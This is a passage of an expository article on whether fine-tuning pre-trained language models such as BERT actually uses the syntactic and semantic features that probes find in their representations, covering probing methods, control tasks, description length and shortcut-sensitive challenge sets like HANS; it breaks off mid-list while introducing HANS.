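# Does end-to-end training make use of the linguistic features in pre-trained representations?

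## The assumption and where it came from

Since about 2018, most systems for natural language processing (NLP) tasks, such as translation, search and question answering, have started from a language model, a neural network trained to predict words in large amounts of ordinary text. The network learns a good deal of grammar and some of what sentences mean from this training, even though nobody labels nouns or subjects for it. Developers can then train it further on examples of a particular task. A common assumption is that this further training will draw on the network's linguistic knowledge wherever the task needs it. If so, a system that has to work out who did what to whom doesn't need a parser or any other explicit analysis of grammar.

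### From a chain of tools to one network

For decades, developers built language systems as chains of separate tools. Programmers hand-coded many of these tools or trained each one on its own, as *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) describes.

Given the sentence "The lawyer saw the actor", a part-of-speech tagger first marks each word's category, identifying "saw" as a verb rather than a noun. A parser then identifies "saw" as the main verb, "lawyer" as its subject and "actor" as its object. Next, a semantic role labeller uses the grammar to work out who did what, with the lawyer as the one who sees and the actor as the one seen. Linguists call this part of meaning predicate-argument structure. It can stay the same when the grammar changes. In "The actor was seen by the lawyer", the subject is the actor, but the lawyer still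 does the seeing. The system for the actual task, such as a question-answering program, comes last and can look up "Who saw the actor?" in the record left by the earlier tools. Anyone can inspect that record, but it is fragile, since a tagger that labels "saw" as a noun leaves the parser without a verb.

The chain reflected a view about language as well as an engineering habit. Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, call the structural analysis of sentences the "beating heart of NLP pipelines for decades". They describe a strong common belief that understanding depends on explicit syntax, a written-out analysis of how the words fit together.

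End-to-end training removes the intermediate records. A single network takes in raw text and outputs the answer. During training, an algorithm compares that answer with the correct one and adjusts the network's weights, from the output layer back to the input, to reduce the error. Leech and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that this works better than the chain once the network and the data are large enough because training adjusts all the layers together, so the early ones come to compute whatever helps the final answer. The conference tutorial *Interpretability and Analysis in Neural NLP* (Belinkov, Gehrmann and Pavlick, 2020) called end-to-end learning the predominant approach in the field.

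Few tasks have enough labelled examples to train a large network from scratch, and pre-training on unlabelled text helps make up for the shortage. BERT, a Google model, is the standard example. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pre-trained it on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to predict whether one sentence followed another in the source. The text had no grammatical labels, but grammar helps with prediction because the word missing from "The lawyer ___ the actor" is almost certainly a verb. After pre-training, the network turns any text into a list of vectors, called the pre-trained representation. Each word piece has one vector, which depends on the surrounding words as well as the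 piece itself.

Fine-tuning is further training of the pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues added a single output layer and chose to "fine-tune all the parameters end-to-end". For a task with three possible labels, this layer adds only 2,304 weights (three for each of the 768 numbers in its input vector) to the smaller BERT model's 110 million pre-trained ones. "The lawyer saw the actor" now passes through the system with no tag, tree or role attached, so any difference in how the system treats the lawyer and the actor must lie somewhere in the numbers.

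The recipe set new records on eleven tasks, and Devlin and colleagues concluded that pre-trained representations "reduce the need for many heavily-engineered task-specific architectures". This conclusion is about engineering, but much of the field went on to make a claim about language, that end-to-end training uses the linguistic features in these representations.

### Natural language inference

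Much of the evidence on whether the step was sound comes from one task, natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if neither holds. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) argued in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* that the task requires little that is difficult except a good representation of what the sentences mean, whereas translation and dialogue mix understanding with other hard problems.

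Their corpus, MultiNLI (MNLI), has 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them for training. The premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, government reports and travel guides. Crowdworkers wrote three hypotheses for each premise they saw: one that was definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect.

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) uses the premise "The lawyer saw the actor" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the lawyer". The right label is neutral, because the actor may or may not have seen the lawyer. A pipeline would reach that label by comparing the roles it had recorded for each sentence and finding that they differ. BERT receives both sentences as one sequence with a marker between them. Both contain the same words, so only word order can distinguish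 their meanings.

A feature is any property of a text that a system could base its answer on. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) divides features into surface and linguistic ones. Whether "the" comes before "a" is a surface feature, because a simple program can check it from the string alone. Whether the main verb ends in "ing" is a linguistic feature, because checking it takes some analysis of the sentence. "Cats who eat mice are purring" has this feature and "Cats who are eating mice purr" does not, though both contain a word ending in "ing".

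For the lawyer and the actor, the assignment of roles determines the correct label. A target feature is one that determines the label in every case, including cases unlike the training data. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. The best-known shortcut in MNLI is word overlap, which means answering "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. Min and colleagues suspect that this shortcut comes from the way the data was collected, since the easiest way to write a sentence that is definitely correct is to reuse the words of the premise. The rule seldom fails within MNLI, but it fails on the lawyer and the actor. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested fine-tuned BERT on such swapped pairs in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), it got 0% right.

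MNLI's own baselines had already shown that a system can label many sentence pairs correctly with little grammar. Williams and colleagues tried a model that represents a sentence as the sum of its word vectors. Such a model ignores word order, so it cannot distinguish our premise from our hypothesis. It still scored about 65%, compared with about 36% for always giving the most common label.

### Presence, extraction and use

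The assumption conflates three claims. Presence is the claim that the pre-trained representation contains the feature, so that some procedure could recover from the vectors, for example, that "lawyer" is the subject of a sentence. Extraction is the claim that the task's examples are enough to recover the feature. Use is the claim that the trained system's answers depend causally on the feature, so that changing it inside the model would change the answers.

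A representation is valuable to the extent that it makes a linguistic feature easier to recover than it is from the raw string. The feature's presence is not enough, because the string contains it too, and any reader of English can identify the subject of "The lawyer saw the actor".

The presence of a feature in a representation also doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will extract it. Wu, Peng and Smith (2020), in *Infusing Finetuning with Semantic Dependencies*, looked for grammatical relations in a representation by training a classifier on 39,832 sentences with the relations marked word by word. One of the inference datasets on which they fine-tuned models, RTE, has about 2,500 training pairs with a single label each. The classifier may well recover a relation that a model fine-tuned on RTE has little chance of finding, because the RTE labels only show whether one sentence follows from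 another.

A model can also be able to extract a linguistic feature without using it. Warstadt and colleagues found that networks pre-trained on small amounts of text could classify sentences by a linguistic feature when no other feature fitted the labels. When a surface feature fitted the labels equally well, the same networks tended to use the surface feature instead. Nor does a feature's presence in a model guarantee its use, since *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) showed that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

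Min and colleagues used the distinction to propose two rival explanations for BERT's trouble with word order. Under the "Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis", the pre-trained representation lacks the necessary syntax. Under the "Missed Connection Hypothesis", BERT extracts the syntax, but fine-tuning never ties it to the task because so few MNLI examples show that it matters. They allow that each hypothesis may hold for different parts of grammar. Fixing a missed connection requires different fine-tuning examples, perhaps only a few, whereas fine-tuning has to teach missing syntax from scratch, one construction at a time.

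Even if a fine-tuned system handles the lawyer and the actor correctly, it might have learned the distinction during fine-tuning. In that case, it uses the feature but didn't get it from the pre-trained representation.

### A weak reading and a strong one

The assumption has a weak and a strong reading, which differ in what they require of the training data. On the weak reading, a fine-tuned system will use a linguistic feature in its representation if the training data make the feature necessary. On the strong reading, it will use the feature even when a shortcut would work as well.

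Suppose every pair with complete word overlap in a training set is labelled entailment. Then "the hypothesis reuses the premise's words" and "the hypothesis follows from the premise" both fit these pairs perfectly. More generally, Warstadt and colleagues point out that any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many rules, so which rule a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, its built-in or acquired preference for some rules over others. The strong reading assumes that pre-training instils a preference for the linguistic rule as well as the means to compute it.

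A developer who wants to drop the parser without first checking the training data for shortcuts needs the strong reading of the assumption, that a model has a strong bias toward using syntax even where relying on word overlap would give high accuracy. Min and colleagues describe this bias as a goal rather than something models are known to have.

The weak reading is safer, but it can be almost trivial. If half the training pairs are counterexamples to the shortcut, a flexible network might learn the right rule without pre-training. The weak reading is therefore informative about pre-trained representations only when a few counterexamples are enough, or when counterexamples of one construction also improve performance on others, both of which the Missed Connection Hypothesis predicts.

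### Who has relied on it and who has doubted it

Signs of the assumption are easier to find than outright statements of it. Leech and colleagues come close when they write that "it is now accepted that neural networks can learn generally useful representations", as opposed to only spurious or narrowly task-specific features. But their claim is about networks in general, and a given system can still neglect the part of a useful representation that matters. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* describes pre-training as meant to encourage a network to extract broadly useful linguistic features before fine-tuning. More often, the assumption appears as a question about whether older tools are still useful. *Syntax Helps ELMo Understand Semantics* (2018) observes that the success of systems without explicit linguistic input "brings into question" whether parse trees add anything,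 but reports that they still did for semantic role labelling.

Wu and colleagues give the fullest account of how general-purpose linguistic modules, trained on expert-annotated data, gave way to general-purpose representations learned from raw text. The new paradigm, they write, is "purporting to automate most of the labor requiring experts", from linguistic theory to annotation and model design. They grant that it improved performance on virtually every task, but list reasons for caution. Some researchers argue from first principles that a system can hardly learn the link between form and meaning from form alone. Also, most of the studies that had found linguistic structure in pre-trained models had looked for syntax, and there was less evidence of semantic structure. Evidence that BERT represents grammatical subjects does not necessarily mean that it represents who did what to whom.

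In November 2020 Ellie Pavlick, a co-author of *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, gave a seminar in Gothenburg about the conflict. Studies of what models represent had found rich linguistic structure, while tests of their behaviour had found that "models consistently fail to use this information when making predictions". In *You can lead a horse to water*, Pavlick (2020) considered whether fine-tuning erases the features or whether there is too little training data. Pavlick's experiments counted against the first explanation and suggested that the second was at most partial. Pavlick thought a better explanation was how accessible a feature is after pre-training, which means asking how easily a model can extract the feature, rather than only whether it is present.

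Another doubt is whether the task requires linguistic structure. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) points out that systems that do well without a parser may have learned the relevant structure on their own, or understanding may depend on that structure less than linguists supposed. Only the first explanation supports the assumption. A sum of word vectors scored 65% on MNLI, which suggests that the benchmark may seldom require the structure, even where understanding does.

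### What each kind of evidence can test

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a linguistic feature from a model's vectors. It tests whether the feature is present in the vectors and, if researchers also count the data or effort the probe needs, how easily the feature can be extracted. It cannot establish that the model uses the feature. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also warns that a powerful probe may have learned the feature from its training labels rather than found it in the vectors.

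Challenge sets, which are collections of test examples on which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, show how a model behaves. If the model fails, the feature may be missing from its representations or present but unused. If it passes, it may be relying on another shortcut that the researchers did not anticipate. Training experiments can show more because the researcher controls the training examples. Experiments with no counterexamples to the shortcut test the strong reading, and those with a few test the weak one. Theory can explain why training leads a network to use one feature rather than another, but usually for networks much simpler than BERT.

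The most direct way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change or remove that feature inside the model and see how its answers change. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) applies a causal measure of this kind at successive points in pre-training to find when individual features begin to matter for performance. It is difficult to alter one feature without changing anything else.

Comparisons with systems that receive a parse help answer the practical question. If the parse helps, end-to-end training either left some of that information unused or never had it. If the parse doesn't help, the result is ambiguous in the way *Schrödinger's Tree* describes. Large models that work from a written prompt need separate tests, because they can answer the lawyer-and-actor question without fine-tuning on inference pairs. A shortcut in MNLI's training labels therefore need not affect their answers,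 though one learned elsewhere still might.

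## What probes can read out of pre-trained representations

Researchers train probes because they can't tell by looking at BERT's vector for "lawyer" whether the word is the subject of "The lawyer saw the actor". Probes supplied most of the early evidence that pre-trained models contain linguistic features, and they are still the easiest way to look for them. It is much harder to say what a successful probe implies for a system that is later fine-tuned on a task.

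### Training a probe and judging its score

To build a probe for grammatical relations, a researcher runs sentences annotated with those relations through the pre-trained model and keeps the resulting word vectors. The researcher then trains a small classifier to predict the annotations from the vectors, leaving the model's weights fixed. In "The lawyer saw the actor", for example, the classifier should output "subject" given the vectors for "lawyer" and "saw", and "object" given those for "actor" and "saw". Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on new sentences.

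The simplest classifier is a linear probe. For each possible label, it multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results, then predicts the label with the highest total. A linear probe that chooses among 45 part-of-speech tags from a vector of 1,024 numbers has about 46,000 weights. The main alternative, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more layers of units between the vector and the labels, so it can learn more complicated rules. An MLP may find a feature that a linear probe misses because the model encodes it in a complicated way, but it is also more able to learn the task itself instead of relying on what the model already encodes.

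A probe's score means little without a comparison, since a probe can tag "the" correctly in any sentence without using the rest of the sentence. One comparison is a lexical baseline, which gives the probe vectors for the words in isolation, so any improvement over it must come from context. Another is a random encoder, which has the pre-trained model's architecture but random weights, so any improvement over it must come from pre-training. Wu and colleagues also use a ceiling, a full parser whose training adjusts the pre-trained model too, to estimate the best score achievable starting from that model.

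### Edge probing and the studies since

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) applied one probe design to eight tasks from the traditional NLP pipeline. The method is called edge probing because it treats each annotation as a labelled link, or edge, between two stretches of text. To identify the role of "strawberry ice cream" in relation to "eat", the probe receives only the vectors for those four words, so any information it has about the rest of the sentence must have reached those vectors through the pre-trained model.

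The table gives some of their results for the larger BERT model. The scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both wrong labels and missed ones.

| What the probe predicts | Words in isolation | BERT vectors | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 |
| Type of phrase | 69.0 | 87.0 | 18.0 |
| Grammatical relation | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 |
| Core semantic roles | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
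| Other semantic roles | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Finer properties of participants | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |
| Difficult pronouns | 53.0 | 61.4 | 8.4 |

The core roles, the one who acts and the one acted upon, depend closely on syntax. Other roles include purpose and cause. The finer properties include whether a participant is aware of what is happening. The difficult pronouns come from sentences such as "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where grammar alone doesn't settle who "they" are. The result on these pronouns is uncertain by about six points either way, and ELMo, an earlier model that reads text in both directions, did no better on them than its lexical baseline.

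Tenney and colleagues concluded that pre-trained models represent syntax well but offer only small improvements on more semantic tasks. Telling the lawyer and the actor apart requires only the core roles, which these models represent well.

They also tested where the information in ELMo's vectors came from. A version of ELMo with random weights above its word layer beat the lexical baseline, but the learned weights accounted for over 70% of ELMo's total gain. Much of the gain came from nearby words, since a simple network that combined each word with two neighbours on either side closed 79% of the gap between isolated words and full ELMo. That network did worse on relations between distant words, whereas ELMo's score for grammatical relations fell by only seven points as the distance grew to eight words.

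*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on syntax in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all later language models. Of the 147 studies that used probes, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from the representations. Probes most often worked best on the middle layers, although most authors found some syntax in other layers too.

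The 85% figure counts what authors concluded, and Graichen and colleagues warn that journals and conferences may favour positive results. The studies also cover a narrow range. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the whole review, and 69% of the articles deal only with English. Researchers have mostly examined parts of speech, agreement and sentence structure, and much less often phenomena that involve both syntax and meaning, such as negation and pronoun reference. The review therefore gives good evidence that BERT-like models represent formal English syntax, but weaker evidence about the features that a complex semantic task might need.

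### Who did what to whom

Wu and colleagues compared syntax directly with predicate-argument structure. They represented syntax with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. They represented predicate-argument structure with semantic dependencies, which link words according to their part in what the sentence describes. In "The lawyer wanted to see the actor", the lawyer is both the one who wants and the one who would see, so a semantic graph can link "lawyer" to both verbs, while a syntax tree usually links it to one. The semantic graph also leaves out words such as "to" that add no meaning.

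Starting from RoBERTa-base, a later variant of BERT, a linear probe for syntax scored 81.7 and a full parser scored 95.2. For semantic dependencies, the probe scored 70.7 and the full parser 94.2. The two tasks have different scoring rules, so the probe scores are not directly comparable. The gap between each probe and its full parser is more useful, at 13.5 points for syntax and 23.5 for semantics.

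The difference is larger for whole sentences. The syntax probe predicted every link and label correctly in 13.9% of sentences, compared with 50.3% for the full parser. For semantics, the figures were 3.1% and 48.5%.

The wider gap shows that pre-training leaves semantic relations less accessible, so fine-tuning has more to do. It doesn't show that the relations are missing. The full parser has extra non-linear layers and trains the whole network on about 34,000 annotated sentences, so it may be extracting information that was already there or learning it from the annotations. Part of the difference might also come from how the systems assemble their answers. The syntax system combines its separate predictions into the best well-formed tree, which can correct some errors, while the semantic system predicts each link separately.

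These results look worse than those of Tenney and colleagues, whose probe reached 94.6 on core roles, but Wu and colleagues' probe had a harder task. In edge probing, which Tenney and colleagues used, the probe is given the verb and the participant and only has to classify how they are related. Wu and colleagues' probe also had to find which words were related, without the hidden layers that edge probing allows. A fine-tuned system for natural language inference is closer to Wu and colleagues' setting, since it isn't given the words to compare.

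The probes scored 77.7 for syntax and 67.7 for semantics on RoBERTa-large, lower than on RoBERTa-base, even though the two models have almost the same ceilings. A bigger network may reach the same final performance while keeping its linguistic features in a form that is harder for a simple classifier to read.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, tried to measure how much of a model's ability to identify semantic roles comes from pre-training and how much from fine-tuning. They pre-trained four small models on Wikipedia text and tested them by having them mark the words in a sentence that answer questions such as "Who took a walk?" At each size, they compared a network with random weights, a frozen pre-trained network and a fully fine-tuned network.

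| Size (millions of weights, without embeddings) | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
| 3.2 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Pre-training added 12 points in the smallest model and 19 in the largest. Fine-tuning added another 8 points in the smallest and 21 in the largest, so its share of the total improvement grew with model size.

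In the frozen condition, the researchers still trained the vectors that represent each word before it enters the network. They did the same for the random network, so the comparison is fair. A word's input vector is the same wherever the word appears, so these vectors alone cannot distinguish "the dog bit the child" from "the child bit the dog". When Griffiths and Musolesi probed the untouched pre-trained vectors with only 500 training examples, they got F1 scores of 10 to 26, depending on the layer and model.

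All four models are tiny by current standards, and the largest was trained on far less text than a model of its size can use. Within those limits, the study suggests that pre-training supplies about half of what a model needs to identify roles. The rest came from fine-tuning on examples with explicit questions about roles, which inference data lacks.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe?

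A high score may reflect what the probe learned from its own training labels. If the vectors preserve all the information in the sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, just as it could from the text.

A part-of-speech probe can score well by memorising words. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the vector for "walk" as a verb every time, without using the word's role in the sentence. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang devised a test for this kind of memorisation. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "walk" might always be tagged as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define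 a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

On ELMo's vectors, a linear probe and an MLP with one hidden layer predicted real part-of-speech tags almost equally well (97.2% and 97.3%). On a control task with random tags, the linear probe scored only 71.2% and the MLP scored 92.8%, which shows that the MLP can memorise much more. When predicting which word each word depends on, the MLP did slightly better on the control task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

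Selectivity can also change conclusions about the model. Linear probes tagged words slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may do well because each word's identity is easier to read from it, rather than because it represents grammar better.

Researchers still use control tasks, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a standard check on probes. But selectivity can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags. That score would make it the least selective probe in the study, but the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the premise that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe. A control label depends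 only on the identity of the word, so the control task is easier when the vectors clearly preserve word identity.

Random encoders raise a similar problem, because probes on them often score nearly as well as probes on pre-trained models. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, trace much of this to the test data. They examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. If "Google" is always an organisation in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test without using context. By their count, memorisation could solve 97% of the test items in one widely used part-of-speech dataset, compared with 32% for semantic roles and 3% for relations between pairs of nouns.

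Removing the items that a probe could have memorised lowered the accuracy of a linear probe on the part-of-speech dataset by 14% with BERT and by 62% with a random version of BERT. For semantic roles, accuracy fell by 7% and 13%, respectively. After the removal, simple probes separated pre-trained from random encoders on many of the tasks. The method did not work on the task of deciding whether two words had any grammatical link, where removing the repeated items lowered accuracy about as much with BERT as with the random encoder.

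This supports the claim that linguistic features are present, since it means that flaws in the tests partly explain the strong scores of random encoders. It also means that older probing scores, especially for parts of speech, overstate how much information probes had to read from context.

### Counting the effort

Another response to the problem is to measure how difficult a feature is for the probe to learn. A feature that takes 100 examples to learn is more accessible than one that takes 10,000, even if the probe reaches the same final accuracy on both. Accessibility matters more than final accuracy for end-to-end training, because the training data may contain few examples that depend on the feature.

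In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure extractability in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the vectors for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the vectors make the labels predictable, she can compress the labels. The minimum description length (MDL) is the smallest number of bits she needs, so a lower MDL means higher extractability.

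Alice and Bob can use a probe to compress the labels. When a probe gives the correct label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 50% and about 0.04 bits when p is 97%. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so a fair count must include the bits needed to get it to him.

Voita and Titov's online code does this by sending the labels in blocks. Alice sends the first block without compression, at log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on that block, and she uses the probe's predictions to compress the next one. They train again on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. If the first block has t₁ labels, the total cost is

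L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | vector),

where the sum covers every label after the first block and each probability comes from a probe trained only on earlier blocks.

For example, suppose 1,000 words each have a yes-or-no label for whether the word is the subject of its sentence, and a sender transmits the labels in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600. With two possible labels, the first block always takes 1 bit per label. The bit counts below are invented to show how the sum works for an easy-to-extract feature and a hard one.

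| Labels in block | Labels already sent | Easy: bits per label | Easy: total bits | Hard: bits per label | Hard: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 200 | 200 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.6 | 120 |
| 600 | 400 | 0.05 | 30 | 0.3 | 180 |
| **1,000** | | | **180** | | **490** |

Without compression, the labels would take 1,000 bits to encode. The easy feature's labels take 180 bits because 100 examples are enough for the probe to predict most of the next block with confidence. After the same 100 examples, the probe for the hard feature is still close to guessing. With more training, both probes might eventually label almost every word correctly, and comparing their accuracy would then show no difference between the features.

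Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe. Its training method removes unnecessary units from the probe. The probe's second and third layers shrank from 1,000 units each to between 33 and 75 on real part-of-speech tags, and to between 137 and 481 on random tags. The two codes gave similar results, which suggests that being able to learn the tags from few examples and being able to learn them with a small probe are signs of the same regularity in the vectors.

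Description length can rank tasks correctly when accuracy does not. On ELMo's word layer, which has no information about context, an MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, computed with the online code, was shorter for the real tags (173,000 bits) than for the random ones (302,000 bits), correctly indicating that the real task was easier. Across the ten probe designs that Voita and Titov tried, accuracy gave the wrong ranking in eight and description length in none.

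Description length also differed between trained and random networks. On part-of-speech tags in a different dataset, a probe scored 97.8% on ELMo's first layer and 95.7% on the same layer with random weights. Encoding the labels took about 192,000 bits with the trained network and 294,000 with the random one.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra dispute that description length is inherently better at detecting grammatical knowledge. They argue that a simple probe can also separate trained from random encoders if researchers first remove the test items it could have memorised. Their objection applies mainly to testing whether a feature is present. To compare how easily a learner can pick up two features that are both present, researchers still need a measure of effort, such as description length or a plot of accuracy against the number of training examples.

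### Features that the task does not need

If a probe passes all these checks, the feature is in the vectors and easy to extract, but the model may still not use it.

Ravichander and colleagues tested this by training networks on versions of MNLI in which a chosen feature could not help. For tense, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not be used to distinguish entailment from contradiction. They then trained the same kind of network on an equal number of ordinary MNLI pairs and probed both networks for tense.

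The results were almost identical. In one design, the probe identified tense 82.8% of the time in the network that could not have used it and 82.9% in the network that could. The results were similar for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The probe's test words did not appear in its training data, so it had not memorised them.

Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been pre-trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the accuracy for tense fell from about 82% to about 61% in that design. This was still above the 50% expected from guessing, and again similar whether or not tense was useful for the task. In another experiment, with artificial strings, they inserted the letter "c" at random into half the inputs. The letter was unrelated to the correct answer, but a probe could still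 detect it well above chance, although less well in networks with smaller vectors.

These networks were older and simpler than BERT, and some of them ignored word order. Even so, the result shows that a model doesn't necessarily rely on a feature that a probe can find. If anything, this applies more strongly to pre-trained models, which start training on a task with many features they learned for other reasons.

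Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how a model can acquire such features even when its only training task is to predict the next word. Their account covers models that read from left to right, such as the GPT models, and not BERT. They divide the training signal that shapes the vector at a given word into three parts:

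- **Direct learning** comes from the prediction of the very next word. It favours features that help with that prediction.
- **Pre-caching** comes from predictions further on. Later positions can draw on earlier vectors, so training can favour a feature that is of no use until several words later. In "The lawyer who met the actors was late", the fact that "lawyer" is singular does little to predict "who", but it helps to choose "was" over "were" later.
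- **Circuit sharing** arises because the network applies the same weights at every position. If a feature is useful at some positions, the network may compute it at others as well.

When Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching and circuit sharing during training on small artificial tasks, probes became much worse at detecting features that were not needed to predict the next symbol. Similarly, a network they trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented squares that did not affect the next legal move, but less accurately than squares that did.

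In small language models trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching made word prediction clearly worse, but probes found parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as before. The direct signal therefore appears to be enough for simple syntax. Pre-caching mattered more for how far into the story a word occurs, a feature that depends on the wider text. Pre-caching explains how a model can come to contain features with no immediate use, but basic grammar is probably not one of them. Because grammar helps predict the next word, pre-training can be expected to produce grammatical features, but a later task may not use them.

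### Whether probe scores predict behaviour

If probes measure the syntax a model uses, models with better probe scores should also make better grammatical choices. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion weights. For each model, they trained three kinds of probe to reconstruct syntax trees from the model's vectors and measured the share of links each probe got right.

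They compared those scores with the models' results on BLiMP, a test of English grammar made up of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has an acceptable sentence, such as "Many girls insulted themselves", and an unacceptable one, such as "Many girls insulted herself". A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

None of the probes predicted the models' overall test scores. The best accounted for about 5% of the differences between models, which was not statistically significant. The probes also didn't predict scores on subject-verb agreement, which should depend directly on syntax. The one exception was agreement between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to, where two of the three probes predicted scores to some extent. Agarwal and colleagues are cautious about this result because a control probe trained on similarities in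 word meaning also predicted one of the grammatical categories.

One possible explanation is that a score for the whole tree is too crude, since most links in a sentence have nothing to do with the error in question. Agarwal and colleagues therefore looked at the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb in an agreement test. In three of the four difficult sets, the probe's success on that link matched the model's success on the pair only 40% to 60% of the time for most models, compared with the 50% expected from two unrelated coin tosses.

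Graichen and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion. Models' median BLiMP scores are above 85% for every type of agreement but below 75% for several phenomena that involve meaning as well as syntax. However, the rate at which probing studies report success hardly varies between phenomena. The probing results therefore don't capture something that affects the models' behaviour.

Thirty-two models are too few to rule out a weak relationship between probe scores and BLiMP scores, and the models might use syntax in a form that these linear probes could not detect. BLiMP also tests a model's word predictions, so it does not show what the model would do after fine-tuning on a task like inference. But if a probe's score cannot even predict how a model handles the grammar the probe was built to find, probing gives little support to the assumption about end-to-end training.

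Agarwal and colleagues measured how much of the tree each probe recovered, not how easily. Ease of extraction might be a better predictor, and in some training experiments description length, which measures it, helps predict which feature a model picks up in fine-tuning. Using description length also addresses much of the complaint that probes learn the task themselves. Ravichander and colleagues' objection still applies, because a feature can be easy to extract and have no effect on the model's answers. Researchers can only find out whether it has an effect by changing the feature inside the model, and by Graichen and colleagues' count only 19% of studies have used such interventions.

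## How fine-tuned models behave when shortcuts fail

Probes examine a model's vectors. Researchers have to look at a model's answers to find out how it does its task, and ordinary test data can mislead them. Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's test pairs in the same way as its training pairs, so the word-overlap shortcut works about as well on both. A model that uses the shortcut can score much like one that works out who did what to whom. Challenge sets help researchers distinguish the two.

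### Building a test that a shortcut fails

Researchers guess which shortcut a model uses, then write examples where that shortcut gives the wrong label, usually alongside similar ones where it gives the right label. For example, a model that relies on word overlap should get nearly every sentence pair right when overlap points to the correct label, and nearly every pair wrong when it doesn't.

With two labels, guessing would score about 50% on both groups, so a score close to zero indicates that the model is following a consistent rule. The score doesn't show whether the model lacks the grammar or just doesn't use it.

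Even a model that scores well on a challenge set may be relying on a shortcut. PAWS-QQP contains pairs of questions that share their words but may differ in meaning, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" In *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, Yu and Ettinger (2021) fine-tuned five pre-trained models on such pairs and got accuracies of 80% to 91%. But a linear classifier given only the distance the swapped words had moved scored 71%. The fine-tuned models also became no better overall at judging phrases such as "law school" and "school law", where only the order of the words differs. Some of their accuracy on PAWS-QQP may therefore have come from a surface feature such as that distance.

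### HANS

McCoy and colleagues built the best-known challenge set for models trained on MNLI, and the swapped pairs on which BERT scored 0% come from it. They named it HANS, for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems. It targets three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap** assumes that a premise entails any sentence made from its words.
- **Subsequence** assumes that a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
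- **Constituent** assumes that a premise entails any complete unit in its parse tree, such as a clause.

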